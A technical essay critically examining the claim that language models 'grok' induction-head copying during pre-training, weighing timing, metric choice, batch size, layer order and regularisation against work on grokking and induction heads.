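The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, is the strangest number. Lv and colleagues give it as 0.1 in the version of the paper revised for NAACL. They used AdamW, a standard training algorithm that rescales each weight's update so that its size depends mainly on the learning rate, not on the size of the gradient. At 0.1, a single step could move a weight by about 0.1, while the weights of a new transformer are typically around 0.02. They also capped the size of the gradient, but this would not help much because of the rescaling. Muckatira and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0005,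 200 times smaller, for a Llama-style model of 130 million parameters. Murty and colleagues, also using AdamW, found that 0.0001 worked best.

So 0.1 is probably a misprint or a base value that a schedule scales down. The true learning rate matters because Lv and colleagues found that a higher rate makes copying appear earlier. Without it, it is hard to say whether 15 billion tokens is late for a model of this kind or expected given its settings.

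### The argument from timing

Lv and colleagues are somewhat careful about the comparison. They put "grok" in quotation marks in their title and write of a potential connection, although by the conclusion copying has become "a special grokking". Their argument from timing has roughly this form:

1. Once the training loss is flat, the model has fitted its training data.
2. Copying random strings is a held-out version of something the model was trained to do.
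3. The jump in accuracy comes from a sudden change in the model.
4. So the model generalises suddenly, long after it has fitted its training data, as in grokking.

Each of the three premises is open to doubt.

### Is a flat loss a sign of fitted data?

In the arithmetic experiments, the network could answer almost every training equation correctly. A language model never gets to that point in a single pass over its data. Its loss levels off well above zero because nobody can predict every next word of a text they have not read. A flat loss means the average prediction has nearly stopped improving, which could happen at any level of skill.

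Lv and colleagues describe the model at this stage as "fitted to the training distribution", and I think the word "distribution" matters a lot here.

A training set is a fixed collection of examples, so a model can fit it by memorising them. A distribution also includes similar text that the model has not trained on, so a model that fits the distribution has already generalised. In a single pass, nearly every batch is new text, so there is no separate curve for memorised examples and no gap between training and test performance for the later jump in copying accuracy to close.

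Muckatira and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work on grokking in pre-training, including that of Lv and colleagues. They try to separate training from validation examples, which the earlier work did not do, by sorting test items by whether the key phrase occurred in the training text.

The argument would be stronger if the models had learned to copy natural text long before they could copy random strings. Lv and colleagues do not test this, but there is indirect evidence from other models in the in-context learning score, a measure that Olsson and colleagues introduced. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th token of a text, the score is

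$$S = \mathbb{E}[\ell_{500}] - \mathbb{E}[\ell_{50}],$$

where both averages run over many texts. The score is normally negative, because a token is easier to predict when there is more text before it. Its unit is the nat, the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms. At −0.4 nats, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, in the geometric mean.

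Some evidence suggests that the score reflects copying. Olsson and colleagues found that it improves abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats of benefit to about 0.4, and that induction heads form in the same window. When they disabled the induction heads in small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the benefit disappeared. They also compared a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after this window, and found that most of the changes were at repeated words. The model became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier cases of "Mrs".

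The window was at about 1–3 billion tokens in their small models. Suppose the score tracks copying on natural text, and the models of Lv and colleagues went through the same change at a similar time. Then those models could copy natural text after at most a fifth of the training they needed to copy random strings. This would support the argument much better than a flat loss does.

But the score is a poor gauge of how well a model copies. It was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, and Olsson and colleagues concluded that only whether the model had gone through the early change seemed to matter. They also warn that a model's mechanisms can change while its score stays constant. If the loss falls from 4.0 to 3.5 at token 50 and from 3.5 to 3.0 at token 500, the score is −0.5 before and after, though the model may have needed new skills to maintain that difference.

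The score also averages over every use of context, such as recognising the topic or the language. Suppose that 2% of the tokens at position 500 are predictable only by copying a long string exactly, and that the loss on these tokens falls from 3 nats to 1. The score then moves by only 0.04 nats, which would be easy to miss. After the early change, a model could therefore get much better at copying natural text exactly while its score seemed to stay the same.

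Even if the score does measure copying, an early rise followed by a late jump on random strings would not be grokking in the strict sense. The model would first copy well from natural text, and later from random strings. The early stage would not be memorisation, because the natural text is also new to the model.

### Random strings as held-out data

In the original grokking experiments, the training and held-out equations came from a random split of the same table. Random strings and web pages have no such common source. The jump may therefore show an existing skill spreading to unfamiliar input.

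The best-known example of such a spread is the "structural grokking" of Murty and colleagues, whose models were late to learn the grammatical rule for forming English questions. In another task, closer to copying, they trained transformers on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting, and tested them on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had not occurred in training. To choose the right closing bracket, the model had to find the matching opening one, which was at least 10 tokens back. Here too, accuracy on unfamiliar patterns kept improving long after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off.

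On the question task, average accuracy on unfamiliar sentences eventually reached a little under 90%, but not every model improved. Murty and colleagues trained ten models at each of several depths, and very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never succeeded. Lv and colleagues tested only one model size, so we don't know whether the late jump in copying depends on depth in a similar way.

Qin and colleagues distinguish this phenomenon from classic grokking because the model moves from one rule to another and does not start by overfitting. Copying could develop in the same way. A model trained on natural text might first learn something like "repeat an earlier phrase if it makes sense here", which works well on English but badly on random strings.

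The late jump in copying accuracy might not require a new rule. Suppose an induction head adds a certain amount to the logit of the token it copies. If that token is a plausible next word, with a probability of 10% before the head acts, adding about 2.2 raises the probability to 50%. If it is a random token with a probability of one in a million, reaching 50% takes an increase of about 13.8. A head that slowly grew stronger throughout training would therefore succeed on natural text first and on random strings much later, using the same circuit.

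One can object that random strings are not so unfamiliar. RedPajama contains a lot of code, which is full of identifiers and other odd strings that recur a few lines later. More importantly, other models have learned to copy random tokens early.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with many combinations of batch size $B$ and context length $C$. They recorded when the prefix-matching score of the best head began to rise, and found that the number of tokens processed by then is approximately

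$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

Model size made no significant difference, and the predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986. For Lv and colleagues' settings of $B = 512$ and $C = 1{,}024$, the formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens, or just under 800 steps. Aoyama and colleagues included this combination in their training runs, though in a model with only two layers.

The formula estimates only when the process starts, and it has no term for the learning rate. Lv and colleagues also raised their learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, which might have delayed the formation of the heads. Even so, the gap between 0.4 billion and 15 billion is large.

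Aoyama and colleagues also tested copying by giving a 125-million-parameter model a block of random tokens twice and counting how often its top prediction in the second copy was correct. This accuracy rose abruptly, only slightly later than the prefix-matching score, in a training run of just 1 billion tokens. So a model about the same size as the one Lv and colleagues used can learn to copy random tokens from far less text. This counts against grokking as a general account of how models learn to copy, and it means that the unfamiliarity of random strings can't be the whole reason for the delay.

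The tests differ in ways that could explain much of it. In the test by Aoyama and colleagues, the token to copy is never more than about 50 positions back, the model sees the correct earlier tokens in the second copy, and each token is scored separately. In the test by Lv and colleagues, the model has to copy six tokens in a row from up to 800 positions back, continuing from its own output.

### Did the model jump, or only the score?

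A continuation counts as correct in this test only if it reproduces the suffix. If all six tokens must be right, and each is right with probability $p$ independently of the others, the chance of success is $p^6$.

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on all six |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 95% would seem to go from almost no copying to fairly reliable copying. Its copying score gains 10 points as per-token accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, and 41 points as it rises from 70% to 90%.

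The errors are probably not independent. Once the model outputs a wrong token, the recent text no longer matches the string it was copying, so the next token is likely to be wrong too. If the six tokens were always all right or all wrong, the six-token score would equal the accuracy per token and would not exaggerate the jump. The real case is probably between this extreme and full independence, so an accuracy of 0.70 per token might give anything from 0.12 to 0.70 on the whole suffix.

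The same problem is central to a dispute about larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps come from the choice of measure. A model's error rate per token may fall smoothly as the model grows, but a measure such as exact string match turns this into a sharp rise in score. Having too few test questions adds to the effect, because small models that occasionally succeed then seem to fail completely. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact string match and a multiple-choice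 grade of either 0 or 1.

According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, nobody had claimed emergent abilities for large vision models, whose developers use less strict metrics. Schaeffer deliberately produced an apparent jump in a vision model by applying a stricter metric.

The argument was about model size, but it applies equally to training time. The best reply so far comes from work on training checkpoints. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-examines two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. With four options, an even spread scores 0.75, while putting 0.7 on the correct option and 0.1 on each of the others scores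 0.12. On both measures, as with accuracy, performance stayed near its starting level until the pre-training loss fell below a certain value, and then improved.

So a continuous measure does not always remove a jump. But this account ties each ability to a level of the loss, and copying fits that pattern poorly. The loss hardly changed while copying accuracy rose sharply, and when Lv and colleagues varied the batch size, models with similar losses differed widely in how well they copied.

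Averaging over several training runs can also hide a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that some discontinuities remain when the measure is changed, including cases in which the results of different random seeds fall into two separate groups. If some runs have acquired an ability and others have not, their average falls between the two groups and represents neither. The copying curve is an average over three seeds, so the individual models may have jumped more sharply than the curve does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities in general as contested.

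We have good evidence that the early formation of induction heads is a change in the model. The prefix-matching score, an average of attention weights with no threshold, rises abruptly. Aoyama and colleagues also tracked the average rank of the correct token among all 50,257 in the vocabulary. Unlike accuracy, the rank improves when the correct token moves from last place to second, and it changed abruptly at about the same time. However, this evidence covers the first few billion tokens at most. For the surge at 15 billion, the copying test itself provides only accuracy.

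Measuring the loss on the six suffix tokens would settle the matter. At closely spaced checkpoints between 5 and 15 billion training tokens, one would give the model the correct earlier tokens at each position and take the average loss $L$ over the six suffix tokens. The model's probability for a whole suffix is then $e^{-6L}$. This does not require the tokens to be independent, because the logarithms of their conditional probabilities add up to the logarithm of the suffix's probability.

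Suppose that $L$ fell in a straight line from 10 nats at 5 billion tokens to 0 at 15 billion. The probability of the full suffix would be 0.25% at 14 billion tokens, 5% at 14.5 billion and 55% at 14.9 billion. An exact-match test would show a dramatic jump, although the model had improved at a constant rate. If instead $L$ stayed high until about 14 billion tokens and then collapsed, the jump would reflect a sudden improvement in the model. The height of the plateau would also help show what the model had learned before the collapse. A model with no information about the next token has a loss of about 10.4, but one that has learned to expect a token from the input, without being able to predict which, could reach about 6.8, assuming that the 900 tokens are all different.

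The same experiment could test the second premise if it included strings from English text that the model had not trained on. Because a model can partly guess how an English phrase continues, the experiment would measure how much the loss on the suffix falls when the phrase has already appeared in the input. If this benefit was large by 2 billion tokens but the benefit for random strings came only at 15 billion, the late jump would be an existing copying skill extending to random strings. If both benefits appeared together at 15 billion, the model would have learned to copy only at that point.

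## Further parallels with grokking in training steps, layer order and regularisation

Besides the late jump, Lv and colleagues draw three parallels between copying and grokking. They found that copying depends on the number of training steps rather than the amount of text, that induction heads form in shallow layers before deep ones, and that regularisation helps models learn to copy. For each finding, they cite a similar result from research on grokking.

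A similarity of this kind is evidence of grokking only if other forms of late or sudden learning would not show it too.

### The same number of steps at every batch size

Lv and colleagues trained two more models from the same initial weights, one with half the batch size and one with twice the batch size. The three batch sizes were 32, 64 and 128 on each of eight processors. They report that all three models developed basic copying after around 38,000 steps, though by then they had processed very different amounts of text.

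| Sequences per step | Tokens per step | Tokens after 38,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 262,144 | 10.0 billion |
| 512 | 524,288 | 19.9 billion |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 39.8 billion |

Models that had processed the same amount of text had similar training losses, but those trained with smaller batches had taken more steps and copied better.

With the batch size held constant, a higher learning rate made copying appear earlier and reach a higher accuracy. Lv and colleagues conclude that copying emerges once optimisation reaches a certain "intensity", which depends on both the learning rate and the number of steps. They suggest that smaller batches, which allow more steps on the same text, may help models develop abilities that the training loss does not reflect. However, smaller batches may also make models worse at acquiring knowledge, since larger batches helped with this in other research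 they cite.

The figure of 38,000 steps may simply be where the large-batch run ended. With the largest batch, a model gets through 40 billion tokens in 38,147 steps. If all three runs used the same 40 billion tokens, this is the last point at which one can compare all three. That would explain why the figure is later than the surge in the standard run, at about 28,600 steps. The result would then be that the three models copy about equally well after the same number of steps. This is still informative, but it does not show exactly when copying began in any of them.

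### What stayed constant when the facts multiplied

Lv and colleagues compare their result with *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, in which the amount of data did not affect the speed of grokking. That experiment used an artificial world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 random relations to other entities. An atomic fact has the form "Barack's wife is Michelle". Two atomic facts can combine into an inferred fact, such as the year Barack's wife was born. The model trained on all the atomic facts and a random portion of the inferred ones, then had to complete held-out inferred facts.

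The researchers varied the ratio $\phi$ of inferred to atomic facts in training. At $\phi = 7.2$, the model took about 50 times as long to generalise as to fit its training set. At $\phi = 18$, it reached 96.7% accuracy on the held-out facts before its training accuracy had levelled off, so there was hardly any delay left. They then fixed $\phi$ at 9 and varied the size of the training set by changing the number of entities. The gap between the training and test curves stayed about the same.

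They explain this by counting the facts a network has to store. Let $n$ be the number of atomic facts. A network that memorises everything stores $(1+\phi)n$ facts. A network that applies the rule needs the atomic facts in its lower layers and at most a second copy in its upper layers, so it stores no more than $2n$. At $\phi = 9$, the memorising network stores $10n$ facts, at least five times as many as the network that applies the rule. This ratio does not depend on $n$, but it grows with $\phi$.

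However, the researchers compared dataset sizes in a plot against passes over the data, and a pass over a larger set takes more steps. With 2,000 entities and $\phi = 9$, the training set has about 382,000 facts, and one pass takes about 750 steps at their batch size of 512. With 4,000 entities, it takes about 1,500. If both models generalise after the same number of passes, the one with more data needs twice as many steps. For copying, the number of steps stayed the same when the amount of text doubled. So "independent of the amount of data" refers to a constant number of steps in the copying paper and a constant number of passes in the other.

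Measuring the delay relative to the time taken to fit the training data does not help either. This relative delay was constant in the experiment on facts, but in pre-training it must change with the batch size, because the loss follows the token count and copying follows the step count. If the loss levels off at 5 billion tokens in all three runs, as it did in the standard one, then copying at 38,000 steps comes after 2, 4 or 8 times that much text, depending on the batch size.

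### Batch size is not dataset size

The comparison has a more basic problem. Grokking experiments use a training set of $N$ examples, and researchers can vary $N$ while training for as many steps as they like. Training in a single pass has no such set to revisit. A larger batch averages the error over more sequences before each weight update, but it does not give the model a larger or smaller set to memorise.

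Changing the size of a finite training set often changes the speed of grokking a great deal. In the arithmetic experiments by Power and colleagues, even a slightly smaller training set could greatly delay generalisation. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports that more data also shortened the delay on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and that the time to generalise rose rapidly as the training set shrank towards a critical size. More data may not help indefinitely, though. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) examines which size gives the fastest generalisation once generalisation is possible, and mentions work on parity tasks in which models generalised from smaller datasets but failed to learn from a larger one within the same training budget.

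These results may not conflict with the constant delay in the experiment on facts. The number of symbols is fixed in the arithmetic experiments, so a larger share of the table also means more equations per symbol. Half of the division table has 4,656 equations for 97 symbols, or 48 per symbol, while 30% has about 29 per symbol. Adding equations is therefore similar to raising $\phi$. The experiment on facts separated the two quantities by adding new entities along with the new facts.

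A comparable experiment on copying would train models for many passes over a fixed collection of texts. It would vary the number of texts and the share that contain repeated strings, holding one constant while changing the other.

Aoyama and colleagues did something like the second part, although in a single pass. They selected natural text so that a chosen share of the training sequences contained at least one repeated pair of tokens, and kept the batch size and context length the same. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply and the induction heads ended up stronger, but the score did not start rising at a significantly different point. This is another difference from the experiment on facts, where the mix of the data had a large effect on when the model generalised. The difference is weak, because the correlation between repetition and onset was −0.64 ($p = 0.12$),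 and a larger set of models might have shown a real effect.

### How many steps the first induction heads take

The formula that Aoyama and colleagues found for the onset of induction heads can also give the answer in steps. For a batch size $B$ and a context length $C$,

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

They fitted it to 35 models with 50 million to about 7 billion parameters. They located the onset in each model by approximating the curve of the prefix-matching score with three straight segments and taking the first bend. The close match between predicted and observed token counts is partly due to the very wide range of batch sizes and context lengths. When they fitted the formula for the number of steps on 80% of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained 77% to 93% of the variance.

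Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by about 23% ($\times 2^{-0.37}$) and increases the number of tokens by about 55% ($\times 2^{0.63}$). Lv and colleagues instead report that the number of steps stays the same and the number of tokens doubles.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a single power law obscures the fact that batch size has less effect as batches grow. At a context length of 1,024, Aoyama and colleagues trained three models at each of several batch sizes. The onset came at about 3,200 steps for batches of 16 sequences, 970 for batches of 128 and 810 for batches of 512. (These figures assume that their table gives base-10 logarithms, as it appears to.) The first eightfold increase in batch size therefore cut the number of steps by about 70%, but a further fourfold increase cut it by only 16%.

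They relate this to the idea of a critical batch size. Each batch gives an estimate of how the weights should move to reduce the loss. In a small batch this estimate is noisy, so adding sequences improves it and training needs fewer steps. Once the estimate is good, adding more sequences makes little difference.

Lv and colleagues used batches of 256 to 1,024 sequences with the same context length, so all of their runs are in the range where the curve is nearly flat. If the later jump behaves like the onset of induction heads, doubling the batch size would reduce the steps needed by perhaps 8 or 9%, or about 2,500 steps for a jump at 28,600. Their results for the standard run are about 9,500 steps apart, which is too coarse to show such a difference.

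We should therefore expect a model trained with large batches to learn a skill in a constant number of steps, even if it never memorised anything first. The models that Aoyama and colleagues trained made only one pass over their text and show much the same pattern. The effect of the learning rate has an equally ordinary explanation. A higher rate moves the weights further per step, so the model will tend to learn any skill that requires them to move a certain distance sooner.

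Some evidence supports the practical advice about smaller batches. Aoyama and colleagues trained on 1 billion tokens with a context length of 1,024 and obtained the best final loss with batches of 64 sequences. Larger batches made induction heads appear in fewer steps, but left fewer steps to learn everything else.

### Early heads, late copying

For the main run by Lv and colleagues, the formula puts the onset of induction heads at just under 800 steps. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a separate formula for when a model's accuracy on repeated random tokens starts to rise, which gives about 1,180 steps.

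The surge in copying accuracy came about 37 times later than the predicted onset of induction heads, or 49 times later using the figure of 38,000 steps. This is a fairly bold extrapolation across different models, training settings and measures, and the low learning rate at the start of the run probably delayed the true onset. But even if the prediction is too early by a factor of five, the surge would still have come more than seven times later than the first induction heads.

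In the copying models, Lv and colleagues found that the in-context learning score levelled off at −0.5 nats after about 4,000 steps. The early improvement in the use of context that Olsson and colleagues saw in other models was therefore complete in these models too, long before the jump.

| Event in the standard run | Steps | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First induction heads | about 800 | extrapolated from Aoyama and colleagues |
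| Accuracy on repeated random tokens starts to rise | about 1,200 | extrapolated from Aoyama and colleagues |
| In-context learning score levels off | about 4,000 | measured by Lv and colleagues |
| Copying accuracy surges | about 28,600 | measured by Lv and colleagues |

Lv and colleagues take the flat score as a sign that copying on the training data had saturated, and they use it to answer the objection that a flat training loss is not the same as a perfect fit. But a flat score does not rule out further progress in exact copying, and copying well from mostly new text does not mean that a model has memorised a training set.

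The formation of the first induction heads and the start of reliable copying over long distances thus seem to be separate events. A head that matches a single token already helps predict names and phrases in ordinary text, but the copying test is harder because it may require matching several tokens at once over a long distance. If the first heads did form within the first few thousand steps, we need to explain why they took another 25,000 or so to become reliable. Grokking in the strict sense would not explain this, because it is a move from memorised answers to a general procedure, and a model with working induction heads already has the beginnings of that procedure.

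### From shallow layers to deep ones

Lv and colleagues also computed the induction score of every head at successive points in training. High scores appeared first in the shallower layers and later in the deeper ones. They see a similarity to the results in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, where part of the circuit for combining facts formed in the deeper layers during grokking.

The published pattern comes from a single model. Lv and colleagues did not disable the deeper heads to test whether copying accuracy fell, so we do not know whether these heads caused the late jump or only formed around the same time.

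The evidence in the experiment on facts is more direct. After grokking, the model completes "Barack's wife was born in" by first using its lower layers, up to layer 5, to look up that Barack's wife is Michelle. Its upper layers then look up when Michelle was born. The researchers replaced the internal state at one place in the network with the state from a run on a different question, and counted how often the final answer changed. When grokking began, the state at layer 5 already contained "Michelle", but replacing it rarely changed the answer. Replacing it changed the answer much more often as grokking progressed. The model probably first associated each whole question with its answer, and only later learned to carry out the second step in its upper layers.

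The same paper describes a second task, in which some of the late development happened below a part of the circuit that was already in place. The model has to compare two people, for instance by age, after learning the age of each. It looks up both ages in parallel in the lower layers and compares them in the upper layers. This model also grokked. The possible answers ("younger", "contemporary" and "older") were present in layer 7 throughout, while the two ages took shape gradually at layer 5. The connections from both layers to the final answer became stronger during grokking.

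Grokking does not require more than one layer. The main network Nanda and colleagues studied had only one, and it consistently grokked modular addition.

There is also little reason to think that development from shallow to deep layers happens only in grokking. Each layer of a transformer works on the output of the layers below it, so a head that relies on certain information can become useful only once an earlier layer provides it. An induction head, for example, needs a record of the preceding token. We should therefore expect many multi-layer circuits to develop roughly in this order, including those a model learns from fresh data at every step.

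The two cases also differ in what the deeper layers do. In the task of combining facts, they carry out a second step that the lower layers do not. In the copying models, the heads at different depths all seem to do the same job, as far as the induction score can measure. The deeper heads may have an advantage because they have more layers below them to collect information about several preceding tokens, which would help a head to choose between positions that match equally well on one token. If so, the late formation of deep induction heads could help to explain the late jump through better matching, with no role for memorised strings.

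The induction score is not ideal for comparing layers either, because it leaves out what other layers contribute. A deep head receives vectors that many layers have already altered, while a shallow head's output goes through many later layers. Some of the apparent difference in timing could come from this simplification.

A simple control experiment would be to train the same 12-layer model on new random strings with repeated stretches, so that it has nothing to memorise, and record the induction scores by layer. If the heads still formed from shallow to deep, the order would be a feature of how transformers learn to copy rather than evidence of grokking.

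### What weight decay does in strict grokking

The third parallel concerns regularisation, which matters in grokking because it gives a network that already fits its training set a reason to change. Nanda and colleagues could follow this change closely because they had worked out how their network adds numbers modulo 113. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For each possible answer $c$, it computes

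$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{113},$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. With a single value of $k$, some wrong answers score almost as high. The network adds up the results for five values of $k$, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

This let Nanda and colleagues separate the rule from the memorised answers. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured the loss on the training pairs, which they call the excluded loss. Removing the frequencies should raise this loss sharply if the network relies on the rule, but only slightly if it has memorised the pairs. They also measured a restricted loss, keeping only the parts of the output that belong to the rule.

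The results divide the run into three phases:

- **Memorisation** (up to about pass 1,400). The training loss and the excluded loss both fell, so the network was getting the training pairs right without the rule.
- **Circuit formation** (passes 1,400 to 9,400). The training loss stayed low, but the excluded loss rose. The network was relying more and more on the rule, even for pairs it had already memorised. The restricted loss started to fall, and so did the sum of the squared weights.
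- **Cleanup** (passes 9,400 to 14,000). The sum of the squared weights dropped sharply as the network lost its memorised answers, and the loss on held-out pairs finally collapsed.

With less weight decay, the whole process took much longer.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason why a network would replace one solution with another when both fit the training set. With weight decay of strength $\alpha$, training minimises the sum

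$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights. Even when every answer is right, larger logits reduce the prediction loss by making the answers more confident, but they usually require larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with small weights.

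Suppose the memorising circuit needs weights of size 10 to reach a given confidence, and the general rule needs weights of size 6. The penalties are then $50\alpha$ and $18\alpha$. Training can reduce the total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the memorising circuit, without changing any answer on the training set.

The delay in grokking depends on learning speed as well as efficiency. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation with two lookup tables, one correct on every input and one correct only on the training examples, and let training adjust the strength of each. Grokking appeared when the general table was more efficient but slower to learn. When the general table was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables were equally quick to learn, the training and test losses fell together.

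Their account also explains the effect of dataset size in the arithmetic experiments, since a network needs larger weights to memorise more examples but not to apply the rule to them. Varma and colleagues tested the claim about memorising by training networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and found that larger training sets did require larger weights for the same logits. At some critical dataset size, the memorising circuit and the circuit that applies the rule should be equally efficient.

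From this they predicted that a grokked network would go back to memorising if they continued to train it on a small enough part of the data. They observed this effect and called it ungrokking. Test accuracy dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the range was the same for different strengths of weight decay. They also trained 200 networks on datasets slightly above the estimated critical size, and at least 6 clearly ended up with only partial generalisation.

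Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking in arithmetic is convincing, mainly because it predicted effects that nobody had yet reported. It is incomplete, since grokking can occur without weight decay, though they suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect. They are also cautious about applying the explanation to language models. In arithmetic, one group of circuits memorises and another generalises, with nothing in between. A language model combines many circuits, for tasks such as spelling and grammar, with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds, and it never fits its training data perfectly.

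### Regularisation in the copying experiments

Lv and colleagues trained further models with either 10% attention dropout, which randomly sets a tenth of the attention weights to zero at each training step, or weight decay of 0.1. Dropout moved the jump in accuracy from 15 billion to 10 billion tokens, although accuracy fluctuated more during training. Both methods raised the final accuracy. The comparison with grokking led Lv and colleagues to try regularisation, and they present these results as a practical benefit of their view.

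An analogy can suggest a useful experiment even if it is wrong. Regularisation improves generalisation in many kinds of model, including many that do not grok, so we would expect it to improve copying anyway. Attention dropout, for example, might encourage a model to develop more copying heads. With a dropout rate of 10%, an induction head that puts all its attention on one token loses that token in 10% of cases. If two heads find the token independently, both lose it in only 1% of cases. Training with dropout would therefore reward redundancy, which might make copying more reliable and help it develop sooner. This is speculation, but it would explain the result without assuming that the model memorises strings.

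The effect of weight decay fits the comparison less well. In strict grokking, stronger weight decay makes models generalise earlier, as Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition and *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* reports for combining facts. In the copying experiments, Lv and colleagues report an earlier jump only for dropout.

Perhaps the weight decay was too weak to matter by then. AdamW multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. A weight with no other updates therefore shrinks to about 37% of its size after $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. The following table ignores any changes in the learning rate.

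| Experiment | $\eta$ | $\lambda$ | Steps to shrink to 37% | Steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Combining facts (*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*) | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 100,000 | about 700,000 |
| Copying, with the learning rate as printed (Lv and colleagues) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | about 28,600 |
| Copying, with a more usual learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 20,000 | about 28,600 |

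The two networks that grokked took 7 to 10 times as long to generalise as an unused weight takes to shrink to 37% of its original size. Two runs are too few to establish a rule, but this is consistent with generalisation having to wait for weight decay to remove a memorised solution. For copying, the ratio is either 286 or about 1.4, depending on which learning rate is right. With the more usual rate, an unused weight would still have about a quarter of its original size at the time of the jump, so weight decay would have had little time to remove a memorised solution.

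More importantly, Lv and colleagues offer no evidence that their models had a memorised solution for regularisation to remove. One could look for such a solution with a version of the excluded loss, by taking training passages in which an unusual string occurs twice, disabling the induction heads, and measuring the loss on the second occurrence at several points in training. If the model groks copying, disabling the heads should raise this loss only a little at first, because the model has memorised the strings, and more later, even while the intact model's loss stays low. If the model never memorised the strings, the intact model's loss on the second occurrence should be high until it learns to copy.

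Ungrokking would be an even more specific test. One would take a small model that copies well and train it further on a limited number of fixed strings. If Varma and colleagues are right, the model should return to memorising when the number of strings is below some critical value, and this value should not depend on the strength of weight decay. They conjecture that weight decay favours induction heads over memorised answers because the heads are more efficient. Testing this requires training examples that a model can solve either from its weights or from its context, and ordinary web text does not supply these in controlled amounts.

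## Competition between memorising and copying in controlled experiments

Several groups have built small tasks that a model can solve by either memorising or copying, and they test for each method separately. Very few results show a transformer memorising first and copying later. More often, the model copies first and memorises afterwards, or memorises and never learns to copy.

### Copying from a fixed set of sequences

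The clearest case of a network memorising before it learns to copy is in an appendix to Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition. Their task uses random sequences in which one stretch occurs twice, such as "7 2 8 3 1 9 3 8 3 1 9 9 2 5", where "8 3 1 9" repeats. The network has to predict the repeated tokens. On a new sequence it can do this only by copying, because the tokens are random. On a training sequence it can also recall them from its weights.

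Nanda and colleagues used a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no feed-forward layers, and kept the other settings from modular addition, including a very strong weight decay of 1. The network grokked copying when it trained on the same 512 sequences throughout, but not when every sequence was new. With new sequences, the loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed. The same contrast appeared in two other tasks, adding five-digit numbers (with 700 fixed problems) and picking out the one token numbered 10 or higher from a sequence of lower ones.

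From this contrast, Nanda and colleagues conclude that limiting the data is both necessary and sufficient for grokking in these tasks. "Sufficient" seems too strong, because they report only one size of fixed training set for each task, and in modular addition their networks with very small training sets had still not generalised when training ended. They also do not report how the induction heads developed in the run with 512 sequences, so we don't know whether the copying circuit grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, as the circuit for modular addition did.

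Other copying experiments with a fixed set of strings to memorise are rare. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) describes one in which two-layer transformers with one head per layer were trained on sequences whose repeated patterns came from a fixed pool. When the pool held fewer than 740 patterns, the models did not learn to copy unfamiliar patterns within 20,000 steps, though they could memorise a small pool. Longer training might have led to generalisation, as it did in the best-known run by Power and colleagues.

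### Items, labels and two separate tests

Most of the controlled work uses a design from *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022). The input is a list of items, each followed by its label, and then a query item whose label the model must supply. The paper uses eight labelled images followed by a query image, all from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each.

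During training, each character always has the same label, so the model can memorise it. If another drawing of the query's character is among the eight, the model can also copy the label from there. Two tests separate these methods:

- **Copying.** The input shows two characters that never occurred in training, with four drawings of each. Their labels are 0 and 1, assigned at random for every input, so memorised labels are useless. Guessing between the two gives 50%.
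- **Memorising.** The characters and labels are those from training, but the query's character is not among the eight. Guessing gives about 1 in 1,600.

This task requires less exact matching than repeating a string, because the model has to recognise that two people drew the same character before it can copy the label. But like an induction head, it has to find an earlier match and output what came next.

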